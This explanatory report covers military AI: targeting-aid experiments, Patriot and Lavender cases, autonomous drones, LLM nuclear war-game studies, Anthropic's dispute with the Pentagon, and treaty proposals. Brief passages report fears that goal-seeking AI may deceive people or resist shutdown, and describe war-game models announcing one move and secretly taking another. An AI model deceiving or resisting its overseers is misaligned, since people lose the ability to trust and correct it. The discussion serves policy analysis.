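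An Australian experiment used a task closer to what a soldier might do. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues asked 81 officer cadets to imagine operating a remote-controlled gun to protect a patrol. Each cadet watched twelve clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger appeared, for example with a rifle or a camera, and decided whether to shoot. Some clips had labels like those image-recognition software adds, and some of those labels were wrong.

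The labels had no detectable effect, good or bad, though a sample of 81 might miss a small one. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, a longer report by the same team (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues), limits the finding to fairly simple situations in which people trust their own eyes.

The most realistic test so far is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Yahli Shereshevsky and Michael Gross. They built a replica of a real targeting program and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to Shereshevsky's summary in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the program, especially if many civilians might die. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed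 information. The team found no evidence of automation bias, though Shereshevsky stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations.

The finding seriously challenges the assumption that soldiers will always do what a computer suggests. But it compares trust in two sources, and an officer might trust a program less than an analyst and still approve too many bad targets from both. The experiments also couldn't reproduce weeks of long shifts with hundreds of names to review. The security writer Bruce Schneier posted the abstract on his blog (*AI for Military Support*, 2026), where one reader wondered whether the soldiers had been more careful because they knew researchers were watching.

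People also follow advice from other people. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US military cadets worked for three months with either a robot or a human adviser, then faced a dilemma about sacrificing soldiers or civilians. After they answered, the adviser recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, which meant more civilian deaths, and 30 of the 62 changed their answer. The proportion was almost the same with robot and human advisers. When the adviser then recommended the opposite, 28 of the 30 changed again. No group answered twice without advice, so some cadets might have changed their answers anyway.

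The results conflict less than they seem to. The Australian cadets, who could see the rifle or the camera for themselves, ignored the labels, while Holbrook's participants, who had only a faint memory of a symbol, mostly gave in. Holbrook's participants who stood by their first answer had been more confident in it (66 out of 100) than those who gave in (49). People seem to resist bad advice when they have good information of their own, and a soldier checking a name on a list may have very little.

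None of these experiments tested a program that is nearly always right. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people make more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varies. An officer who has seen a program get 200 targets right has some reason to stop checking, and so could be more likely to miss a mistake than the people in these experiments were.

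### The Patriot shootings

Patriot is an American system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base, killing both crew members. Ten days later, Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

The system had classified the Tornado, based on its flight path, as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars such as the battery's own. Patriot also has equipment that signals approaching aircraft to identify themselves, but it failed to recognise the Tornado as friendly. As far as the crew could tell, a missile was coming straight at them, and they had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

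The British inquiry found that the US Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and that their training focused more on generic threats than on spotting false alarms. It did not attribute the accident to carelessness by the crew. If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its course changed. In 2005 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, likewise noted that Patriot operated largely automatically and that its crews had learned to trust the software. Horowitz and Kahn describe the accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid. They say a standing practice of relying on automatic settings contributed to these failures.

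The people in the Tornado case were in the loop and could have held fire. But they could see the aircraft only through the system that had misclassified it, and the army had taught them that hesitation might kill them. Automation bias is therefore only part of the explanation, and the people who wrote the training share the blame.

In 1988, by contrast, the crew of the *Vincennes* shot down an airliner after rejecting correct information from the ship's computers. A rule requiring crews to trust computers less, which might have saved the Tornado, would not have saved the airliner.

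### Errors and crimes without AI

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ray Ramos (2026), a former US Army Ranger, describes an error that involved no AI. In August 2009, he was leading a platoon in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan, twenty hours into a firefight. Intercepted radio messages indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire, and they hit the wrong position. A bullet wounded one Ranger, and a ricochet nearly blinded another. Ramos immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his.

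Ramos thinks a program comparing the sensor feeds and pointing out contradictions might have prevented the mistake, but he still opposes letting a machine make the decision. He writes that a child crouching by a road might be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. In his view, a soldier uses context and behaviour to tell which, while a computer compares pixels with learned patterns. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open sea and in well-organised airspace.

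His testimony is valuable partly because it counts against his own side. He was wrong despite having experienced soldiers, good communications and full authority. But his exception for the air may be too generous, since the Patriot batteries' mistakes involved aircraft. The exception would hold only if friendly aircraft could identify themselves reliably, which they couldn't do in 2003.

Soldiers can also kill unlawfully while in full control of their weapons. In 2020 an Australian inquiry led by the judge Paul Brereton reported credible evidence that 25 military personnel had been involved in unlawfully killing 39 civilians or prisoners in Afghanistan. Such cases are why Ronald Arkin hopes for machines that would behave better than soldiers. They mean that a fair test of any targeting system would compare it with what soldiers actually do, though they don't show that better-behaved machines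 exist.

### Lavender

In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972* that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants in the early weeks of the war. His sources, all Israeli intelligence officers, said that officers sometimes spent about twenty seconds on a name before approving an attack, mostly to check that the person was male. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) cites the report as an example of humans being present without overseeing anything, since officers neither examined nor understood how the system classified people.

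The Israeli military, which calls Lavender a database, denied that it uses an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It said that analysts must examine each target independently. An article in the legal magazine *JUSTICE* adds that the military has procedures to encourage critical use of such systems, but the article gives no figures on how often officers reject a recommendation.

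Both sides agree that Lavender exists and that people formally approve targets, but they disagree about what the program does and how carefully people check its output. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) notes that most of the public information comes from reporters' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts. Outsiders can't inspect the records that would settle the disagreement.

Kahn and colleagues think early reports of approvals within seconds were probably wrong. Citing a later *Washington Post* investigation, they say that Lavender's use reflected the levels of confidence that Israeli commanders were willing to accept. If so, people made the important choice earlier, when they decided how strong the evidence against a person had to be. This would be little reassurance if the threshold was low. An officer who received a name would still need time and separate information to catch a mistake.

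At twenty seconds each, one officer could go through 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. At an hour each, the same list would take more than eighteen years of full-time work. In practice, many officers would have shared the work, and the military did not attack everyone on the list. But a few extra minutes per name would have required either far more staff or far fewer targets, so commanders could not have let each officer decide how much checking to do.

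The Israeli experiment doesn't disprove the 20-second claim. Soldiers who distrust a program in a study may still approve its suggestions quickly if their superiors demand a certain number of targets a day. The cause would then be policy rather than automation bias, and teaching officers to be more sceptical would change little.

Shereshevsky is more worried about scale than about bias. The law of war permits attacks on military targets but doesn't require them, and armies have often attacked fewer than the law allowed simply because they couldn't find or strike them all. As an example, he compares a human team that identifies a hundred targets in a year with a program that produces fifty a day. Even if every target were lawful, the program could lead to far more destruction. He says this argument is theoretical, and that nobody knows whether an army fighting a hated enemy in a city would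 destroy much less without such programs. Even so, careful approval of each target would not solve this problem.

### The campaign against Iran

The United States has used AI-assisted targeting on a large scale in its 2026 war alongside Israel against Iran. CSET's *Beyond Targeting* cites a March update in which the US commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said 5,500 targets had been struck. Kahn and colleagues, relying on a Bloomberg report, say US Central Command used Maven extensively and senior commanders received information in minutes that used to take hours or days.

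Analyst Jean-Marc Rickli of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy put the pace at up to 1,000 targets a day, in an AFP story published by Gulf News as *Can humans stay in control as AI transforms modern warfare?* (2026). His figure is unofficial. It would mean a target every 86 seconds, day and night. But many teams can work at once, and planners had probably studied some of the targets for years, so we can't tell from the rate alone how long anyone spent on a particular strike.

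It is much less clear what the people did. Global Security Review's *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle* says people still approve the final actions in Maven, but warns that the program's recommendations can encourage them to agree instead of scrutinising. The British defence institute RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* says that how much people oversaw the AI functions used in Iran "remains unclear". It adds that if software automates judgments about proportionality, senior officers must understand how accurate the software is.

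The public record shows that the campaign in Iran was fast and that AI helped make it so. It doesn't show whether Maven chose targets by itself, or whether the people approving them exercised much judgment, so the evidence doesn't clearly favor either view on whether humans were in control. Central Command could resolve most of this by publishing how many recommendations its officers rejected, how long they took to review them, and how many strikes hit something other than the intended target.

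### Drones that nobody is flying

The evidence on fully autonomous attacks is even thinner. The swarm attack near Bakhmut took place in 2024, but news outlets reported it only in 2026 and described it as a one-time test. Castellanos-Jankiewicz gives the number of drones and the minimum number of deaths, but to explain how the weapons worked, he quotes Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone maker with an interest in showing that such weapons are effective.

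Kokhanovskyy's boast that everything in the chosen area would be dead is also an odd recommendation for a targeting system, because it doesn't show that the drones can tell a soldier from a medic, or from a man with his hands up. To judge that, we would need to know what else was in the field and what the software rejected as targets. The crew's real control was in choosing the field and the moment of launch. This may have been enough if only enemy soldiers were fighting there, but one test on one field can't show that the method would be safe near a village.

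The evidence is somewhat better for the Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026, because the account of how it flew rests on forensic analysis. But investigators can more easily tell what equipment a recovered drone carried than what its operators intended, and Castellanos-Jankiewicz doesn't explain how they established that the target was a gas station's propane tanks.

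The drone failed to clear a building, so its software does not seem to have selected these people as targets. A pilot with a working link might have steered away, but pilots also hit buildings. The clearer failure was the decision to launch, which the operators could not correct once the drone was flying without a link.

Neither incident shows how often autonomous drones hit the wrong people compared with piloted ones. Russian crews with full control of their drones have killed hundreds of Ukrainian civilians, some apparently on purpose. AFP reports that autonomous weapons are not yet in widespread use, so there may be too few attacks for a fair comparison. An army that had the figures would also have little reason to publish them if they showed a high error rate.

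### Which forms of control are real?

The evidence best supports control by a person who can see the target independently of the program's recommendation and has time to look. The Australian cadets were in this position, as were the West Point cadets in the easier rounds. The studies are small or artificial, but their results are consistent with the accidents. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado could have held fire, but they had neither an independent view of the target nor time to look.

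Honest information about reliability also seems to help trained people. The West Point cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of cases when the adviser was described as thoroughly tested, and in 4.6 per cent when it was described as still in training. Whether the adviser was human made little difference. This is roughly what an army should want. But the researchers supplied these descriptions, and in a war they would come from a manufacturer or a procurement office with an interest in defending its program.

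The evidence for on-screen explanations is mixed. In the Israeli experiments, they reduced distrust and, according to the abstract, encouraged more thoughtful evaluation. Kahn and colleagues caution that explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can increase misplaced trust. Explanations also don't work as a safeguard if they make officers more willing to approve every target, good or bad. Holbrook's team suggests making people deliberate before they see the advice, or showing the advice only on request. This approach is promising, but the experiment they cite tested it on planning healthy meals.

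If an officer approves a name in twenty seconds knowing only what the program displays, the approval looks nominal, whether or not that is what happened in Gaza. A veto window of a few seconds also looks nominal, except against targets that people have good reason to classify in advance, such as incoming missiles. A "kill switch" gives no control over a jammed drone, so people can only choose where to send it, for how long, and what it may attack. Nobody has good field data on how well those limits work, but Zaporizhzhia shows the danger of choosing a target among civilians and trusting the drone to reach it.

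Much of the control therefore belongs to people who never see the individual target. They decide how many targets an officer must process in a shift, how certain the program's identifications must be, and whether an officer who rejects a target will get into trouble. The studies of individual operators hardly cover these decisions, though the Patriot inquiries did. If an army wants its officers' approval to be meaningful, it will have to limit how many targets each officer handles and accept that some lawful targets will escape during the checks.

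## What do AI scientists and AI companies say about military use?

Outside companies often build the software that proposes targets, while armies decide how many of those targets an officer must check. The scientists and executives behind that software disagree about its dangers. Better engineering might remove some of these dangers but would make others worse.

### Unfamiliar scenes, tricks and unexplained answers

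Nobody can be sure how a machine-learning system will treat a scene unlike the examples it learned from. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models (programs trained on huge amounts of text to write answers and carry out tasks). In his *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he wrote that today's most advanced systems "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". American officials have argued that thorough testing can establish reliability, though it can do so only for the conditions that the testers thought to include.

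An enemy will look for conditions that a system's engineers did not prepare it for. In his 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*, Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, describes a test in which eight US Marines tried to approach a detection system that engineers had trained on people walking. Two somersaulted, two hid under a cardboard box and one dressed as a fir tree. The system detected none of the eight. Engineers can retrain a system to recognise a moving box, but the enemy can then try something else, so the advantage goes to whichever side adapts faster.

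It is also hard to explain why a large neural network gave a particular answer. "This is a fundamental black box," Judge Neomi Rao said of Claude at a court hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. After a wrongful attack, investigators may therefore be unable to tell whether the same fault will recur, which they need to know even if the army judges AI by its results. An army could judge soldiers that way too, since they can't fully explain their split-second decisions either.

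### Cheap weapons in large numbers

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, is more worried about autonomous weapons that work. If a weapon needs no operator, one person can launch as many as they can afford. In his 2021 Reith Lectures for the BBC, he argued that a shipping container could hold a million small armed quadcopters. Unlike a nuclear bomb, they would be cheap and could pick out a particular group of people to kill.

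Scharre disputed this scenario in 2017, after Russell helped make *Slaughterbots*, a short film about it. He argued that governments were unlikely to mass-produce such drones for killing civilians, that defences existed, and that states could keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists. Evidence since then from the war in Ukraine partly supports both men, because Russia and Ukraine build small armed drones in enormous numbers but also stop many of them with jamming and nets.

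Greater accuracy would make Russell's problem worse by making each drone more useful to a murderer. A rule that a person must choose each target would help, since an attacker would then need many operators to launch many drones. But a terrorist would ignore the rule, so governments would also have to control who can get the weapons.

### Machine speed and machine aims

On 6 May 2010, automated trading helped drive American share prices down about 9 per cent in minutes, before they largely recovered. Stock exchanges can halt trading when prices fall too fast. Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018) warns of a "flash war", in which opposing weapons react to each other in a similar way and nobody can halt them. Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) describes Scharre's worry as algorithms acting faster than people can deliberate.

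If two swarms clash, their governments' leaders can still decide to treat it as an accident rather than go to war. How much time they would have to decide depends on what the swarms destroyed. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, accept that speed can be a weakness in a crisis, when leaders may need to slow things down. But they think users can restrain language models by quite simple means, and they ran an experiment to show it.

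Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks, have a more radical fear, that people may lose control of AI itself. In his Nobel banquet speech in December 2024, Hinton named weapons that decide for themselves whom to kill as a near-term danger. The longer-term threat, he said, is that people may be unable to control machines more intelligent than themselves. Bengio worries that AI systems trained to pursue goals may deceive people or resist being shut down. In 2025 he founded a non-profit organisation, LawZero, to develop AI without goals of its own. Yann LeCun, who shared the award with them, has dismissed such fears and argues that intelligence doesn't bring a wish to dominate.

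Language models can depart from the goals of the people who trained them, and the risk grows when they act with little supervision. This is uncontroversial, and both sides in a lawsuit between Anthropic and the US government accepted it. It is a much weaker claim than saying that a machine would turn weapons on its owners. But if Hinton and Bengio are right, an officer's approval of each strike would be a weak safeguard, because a system with its own aims could mislead the officer. It would then be safer to keep such systems away from weapons altogether.

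### Language models as national leaders

Several research teams have tested how language models behave in a crisis by having them play governments. In the best-known early study, by Rivera and others in 2024, a single model played eight imaginary nations in each run, responding to one another over 14 simulated days. Each day the nations chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack. According to Elbaum and Panter's summary, all five models tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly and unpredictably. The worst was a version of GPT-4 that had not been through the usual training on human feedback.

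Elbaum and Panter repeated part of this experiment with a small model, Mistral-7B, which they chose because its makers had done little to train it for safety. They ran each version ten times. The average escalation score was 6.37 under the original settings. Adding an instruction of fewer than 50 words to think privately about de-escalation before acting cut the score to 2.76 and eliminated nuclear attacks. Making the model's word choices less random reduced the score to 3.33. They concluded that calls to restrict language models in national security were premature.

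The experiment shows that the way people set up a model greatly affects its behavior. If 50 words can more than halve a model's aggression, other words can presumably increase it, and an officer reading the model's advice may not know which instructions it received. The researchers also didn't measure whether the calmer nations achieved their objectives.

Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran a more elaborate test in which three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, led fictional nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each rival and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

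Payne reports that 95 per cent of games reached what he calls tactical nuclear use, meaning the use of nuclear weapons on the battlefield. No model made a concession, even when losing. At most, models reduced their level of violence. The table shows how often each model reached three levels of escalation.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use or higher | Threat of all-out nuclear attack or higher | All-out nuclear war |
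|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Each model played 14 sides, counting both sides of the game against itself, so 7 per cent is a single case. GPT-5.2's behaviour varied most with the circumstances. It was cautious without a deadline and lost every game against the other models, but with a deadline it went to the tactical level or beyond in every game and won three-quarters of them. Payne suggests that training had made it reluctant to escalate, but that the prospect of certain defeat could overcome this. If so, a safety test without time pressure could miss a model's willingness to escalate when it faces defeat.

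"The agents are sanguine about crossing the nuclear threshold," Payne said in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026). But some of the results overstate the models' willingness to escalate, because the game included random accidents that replaced a model's choice with a more violent one. Accidents caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars, as Payne acknowledges, and only Gemini chose one deliberately. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, points out that accidents could only escalate the conflict and that Payne's totals include all 46 of them.

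The tactical figures also seem to include every action above a certain point on Payne's scale, including the threat of all-out attack. In one game, Claude wrote that such a threat stayed "below actual nuclear use". Some games counted as nuclear use may therefore have involved only threats.

### A larger test with different results

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) used a simpler method on a much larger scale in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI. They gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts, with different countries in the leading role, and asked each question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, a model could do nothing, threaten or use conventional force, or threaten or use nuclear weapons.

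Each model chose nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers to these scenarios, but chose nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent, depending on the model. Asked each crisis question five times, a model gave the same answer every time for only 43 per cent of the questions. For 24 per cent, it chose a nuclear option in some attempts but not in others. The models chose nuclear options in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea, compared with 10 per cent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues caution that this difference isn't necessarily bias, because countries do have different nuclear policies.

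Both studies tested GPT-5.2. It almost never chose to use nuclear weapons when asked a single question, but it often escalated to Payne's nuclear levels in a long game with an opponent and a deadline. This is good evidence that the set-up strongly affects the result. Touchent's *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) put nine models in the same nuclear game and varied only the language. Some recommended a strike far less often in Japanese than in English.

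### Why a game may not predict real use

In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) object that war games exist to study human judgment, so a game between language models can't be used to learn how human leaders would act. They also attribute the models' aggression to training data, which seldom includes frank private discussions about restraint. Published writing on nuclear strategy, they say, is mostly about threats and resolve, and governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons.

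This is right about human leaders, but an army that plans to take advice from a language model needs to know how the model behaves. For that purpose, other differences between the games and reality matter more. Payne's games had winners and often rewarded aggression. The models may have correctly treated nuclear war as a move in a game. Their bluffing, which Payne calls deception, is also weak evidence for Bengio's fear, because the rules offered them the option of announcing one thing and doing another.

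Multiple-choice questions are also artificial, because they can leave out options that a real adviser could suggest. When Jensen and colleagues added "none of the above" to 24 answers about arms control, models picked it 14 times, each time with a proposal to cooperate if certain conditions were met. Military versions of these models would also have their own instructions, documents and tools, and people would discuss the advice before acting on it. Payne himself writes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions.

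A more useful experiment would give the same crisis to teams of experienced officials, some with a model's advice and some without, and compare their decisions. The existing studies do justify a rule that staff using such a model never rely on a single answer, because one recommendation to threaten nuclear attack may result from little more than chance.

### Anthropic's refusal

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the military allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for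 Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

Amodei explained the refusal publicly on 26 February 2026. He wrote that the technology was unreliable, that fully autonomous weapons can't be counted on to show the judgment of trained troops, and that they need guardrails that don't yet exist. He had offered to help the Pentagon with research on reliability, but it had not accepted.

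Amodei wrote that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", and he supports partially autonomous ones like those used in Ukraine. He does not argue, as Peter Asaro and Pope Leo do, that a machine must never decide to kill, so Anthropic could drop its refusal if the technology improved. He also defines fully autonomous weapons narrowly, as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely", whereas the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon includes those that a person supervises and can stop.

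### The Pentagon's argument

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered in January that every AI contract allow "any lawful use". When he met Amodei on 24 February, he called Anthropic's concerns understandable but said other suppliers would never have a veto over the department. Three days later he accused the company of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He wrote that those decisions belong to the president and the American people, "not unelected tech executives".

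According to DW, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the military didn't want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, the dispute was mainly about who would decide in future, rather than about any planned weapon. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Amodei, later raised a more practical objection, saying Anthropic's leaders had told him the department would have to call the company in real time to request an exception.

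The Pentagon's argument is serious, because voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's board, and a commander can't phone a supplier while a missile is on its way. But a manufacturer doesn't take command of the army by refusing to vouch for its product in a particular use. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its restrictions on use. The department was also free to choose another supplier, and Amodei offered to help it switch.

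### The designation and the two rulings

On 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that the company was a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through whom an adversary might sabotage or spy on military systems. He also barred defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. The formal designation followed on 3 March. The next day, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

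In his memorandum justifying the designation, Michael warned that AI models are "acutely vulnerable to manipulation" and that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a war. His warnings resemble those of AI scientists, but the Pentagon used them against a supplier that wanted limits on autonomous weapons. Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws.

On 27 August, the California court ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. It found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising its views and had denied it a fair chance to respond. It also found no factual basis for the fear of sabotage. Once Claude is running on military systems, Anthropic can't see users' questions, change the model or shut it down. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

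On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result in the case about the other law, by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that weighing the risks of new technology was Hegseth's responsibility and that he had not exceeded his powers, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. In April the same court had refused to suspend the designation, partly because it didn't want to manage how the military obtained AI during an active conflict.

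On 13 October, Anthropic petitioned the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), Morse thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it, because it has overturned similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in mid-November.

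The courts were deciding how far the government may go against a supplier it distrusts, not whether autonomous weapons are safe. But the appeals ruling could make other companies less willing to insist on limits, because it means the government could treat them the same way. AI's unpredictability is a poor reason to single out Anthropic, since its competitors' models are unpredictable too.

### OpenAI and Google

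OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, reached its own deal with the Pentagon as Anthropic's talks collapsed. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines", including a ban on using its technology to direct autonomous weapons. The contract is weaker, because it forbids using the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons" only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Pentagon policy doesn't require a person to approve each attack, so the Pentagon could cross OpenAI's red line without breaching that clause.

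OpenAI replies that it has other protections. Its models run only in the cloud, not on the weapons, and it operates its own safety filters, can check for violations and has security-cleared employees involved. The company is confident that these measures rule out fully autonomous weapons, which it says would need a model on board. That is reasonable for a drone whose radio link is jammed, but a model in a data centre could still choose targets and send them to connected drones with no person in between. To prevent this, OpenAI's filters and staff would have to recognise what the military was doing.

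OpenAI also says that its contract locks in today's laws and policies, so later changes to them couldn't loosen the limits. Howard and Versweyveld (2026) conclude in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* that this appears to be wrong, based on the published wording and American contract law. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei called the safety layer in the deal "safety theater".

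Google once had the broadest public commitment of the three. In 2018, after employees protested against its work on Project Maven, the company pledged not to develop AI for weapons whose main purpose was to injure people. It removed the pledge in February 2025. In its new principles, Google promises appropriate human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law, but it doesn't rule out weapons. Two senior executives, James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, wrote at the time that democracies should lead in developing AI. A year later, more than 100 Google employees asked for limits on the military use of Gemini models, similar to Anthropic's limits, according to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026).

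### Can a company's terms be a form of human control?

A supplier's terms can resemble the limits that SIPRI and the ICRC recommend for weapons, because in both cases people decide in advance what a system may not do. The supplier is often well placed to set these terms because it knows better than its customers how its models fail. But the terms only work if somebody can enforce them. Anthropic's restriction was clear, but the California court found that the company had no technical means of enforcing it and couldn't directly see how the military used Claude. OpenAI's terms are more weakly worded, but the company is better able to check whether the military follows them.

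A company that could effectively enforce its limits on military use would also have the kind of power that the Pentagon says it cannot accept. Michael feared that Anthropic could interfere with Claude in the middle of an operation, but Anthropic had no way to do this. OpenAI keeps "full discretion" over its safety filters and runs its models in the cloud, so it seems more able to interfere than Anthropic ever was. A safeguard that can stop an unlawful attack might also block a lawful one by mistake, and soldiers might die as a result.

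A company's terms are also easy to get around. Hegseth said he had many other suppliers, and an army can use models that anyone may download and run. Unless a company is well ahead of its competitors, its refusal affects who supplies the software more than how the army uses it. A company can also change its policy, as Google did, without asking voters or the people its products might harm.

Even if a company's terms worked perfectly, they would cover only part of the problem. Anthropic's terms excluded lethal autonomous warfare, but Amodei says the military uses Claude for intelligence analysis and operational planning. If Claude proposed targets and an officer hurriedly approved them, the restriction on autonomous weapons would probably not apply.

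A supplier's refusal could still matter after something goes wrong. Suppose a company warns in writing that its model isn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, a commander uses it in one anyway, and the weapon kills civilians. The commander would struggle to claim that nobody had foreseen the danger, and a prosecutor could use the warning as evidence of recklessness. The company's detailed test results would be stronger evidence than a general promise not to build weapons.

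## What rules are proposed, and which governments back them?

A company's terms apply only to its own software, and the company can rewrite them. Only governments could impose lasting limits on every supplier and army. Their options range from banning all lethal autonomous weapons to letting each state make its own policy.

| Proposal | What it forbids | Whom it binds | How anyone would check |
|---|---|---|---|
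| General ban | All lethal autonomous weapons | States that join | No agreed method |
| Two-tier treaty | Unpredictable weapons and weapons that target people; it limits the rest | States that join | Mainly each state's own tests and legal reviews |
| Separate anti-personnel ban | Weapons that target people | States that join, perhaps without the major powers | Possibly national reports, as with landmines |
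| Protocol restating existing law | Weapons and attacks that are already unlawful | CCW members that accept it | Each state's own legal reviews |
| Political Declaration of 2023 | Nothing; it lists good practices | Nobody legally | No outside checks |
| Texts of the REAIM summits | Nothing; they list principles | Nobody legally | No outside checks |
| National policy alone | Whatever the government chooses | That government's forces | Its own officials, and sometimes legislators or courts |

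### How much to ban

By 2020 about thirty governments had called for a general ban, and Pope Leo has since encouraged states to move towards one. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, says international law should forbid machines with "fully delegated power" from taking human life (*As AI evolves, pressure mounts to regulate ‘killer robots’*, Global Issues, 2025).

The reach of such a ban depends on how it defines an autonomous weapon. A ban that used the ICRC's or the Pentagon's definition would outlaw the automatic guns that defend warships against missiles, and few navies would give up those guns. Governments could easily accept a ban limited to weapons that nobody can control at all, but it would prohibit almost nothing that armies want.

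The two-tier approach is meant to avoid this problem by banning the most dangerous weapons and regulating the others. Its main advocates are the ICRC and Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups. In Al-Monitor (2026), Laurent Gisel of the ICRC stresses that his organisation wants to ban only autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects the operators can't adequately predict. UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the ICRC's president asked for the same two bans in August 2026. According to JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026), they count a weapon as unpredictable if either its design or the way somebody uses it makes its effects unpredictable. A munition that behaves predictably over open sea could therefore be banned from use over a town.

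For the remaining weapons, the ICRC wants human supervision and limits on time, area and targets. In August it asked the Geneva negotiators to restore a rule from earlier drafts that confined autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars.

Many governments now say they support two tiers, but they put different weapons in the first one. France and Germany have proposed banning weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command. The ICRC would also ban some weapons that a commander has chosen and launched with care. In September 2026, diplomats disagreed about whether the Geneva group's new report followed the two-tier approach. France and Spain said it did, while Cuba complained that it didn't, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory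 meeting held the following week. The transcript is computer-generated and garbles names and acronyms, so it is a better guide to the gist of each position than to the exact words.

One way to tell what a government means by "two tiers" is to check whether its first tier would prohibit anything that the law of war now permits. The ICRC's first tier would, because it would ban weapons that target people, even in attacks that a lawyer might have approved.

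### Weapons that target people

The ICRC's draft would prohibit states from developing or using an autonomous weapon "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". That wording closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the Ottawa Convention, the 1997 treaty that bans such mines. The draft would also prohibit any autonomous weapon with a target profile that represents people in some other way.

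This rule would make the munition circling over the trees illegal, however accurate it was and however carefully the commander had chosen the place. A munition that targets tanks would stay legal even though it kills the crew, because its profile represents a vehicle. An engineer could write a profile for a rifle, a muzzle flash or a mobile phone and argue that the weapon targets an object. The clause about representing people in some other way would probably cover most such profiles, but lawyers could still dispute whether the profile of a soldier on a motorcycle represents a person or a vehicle.

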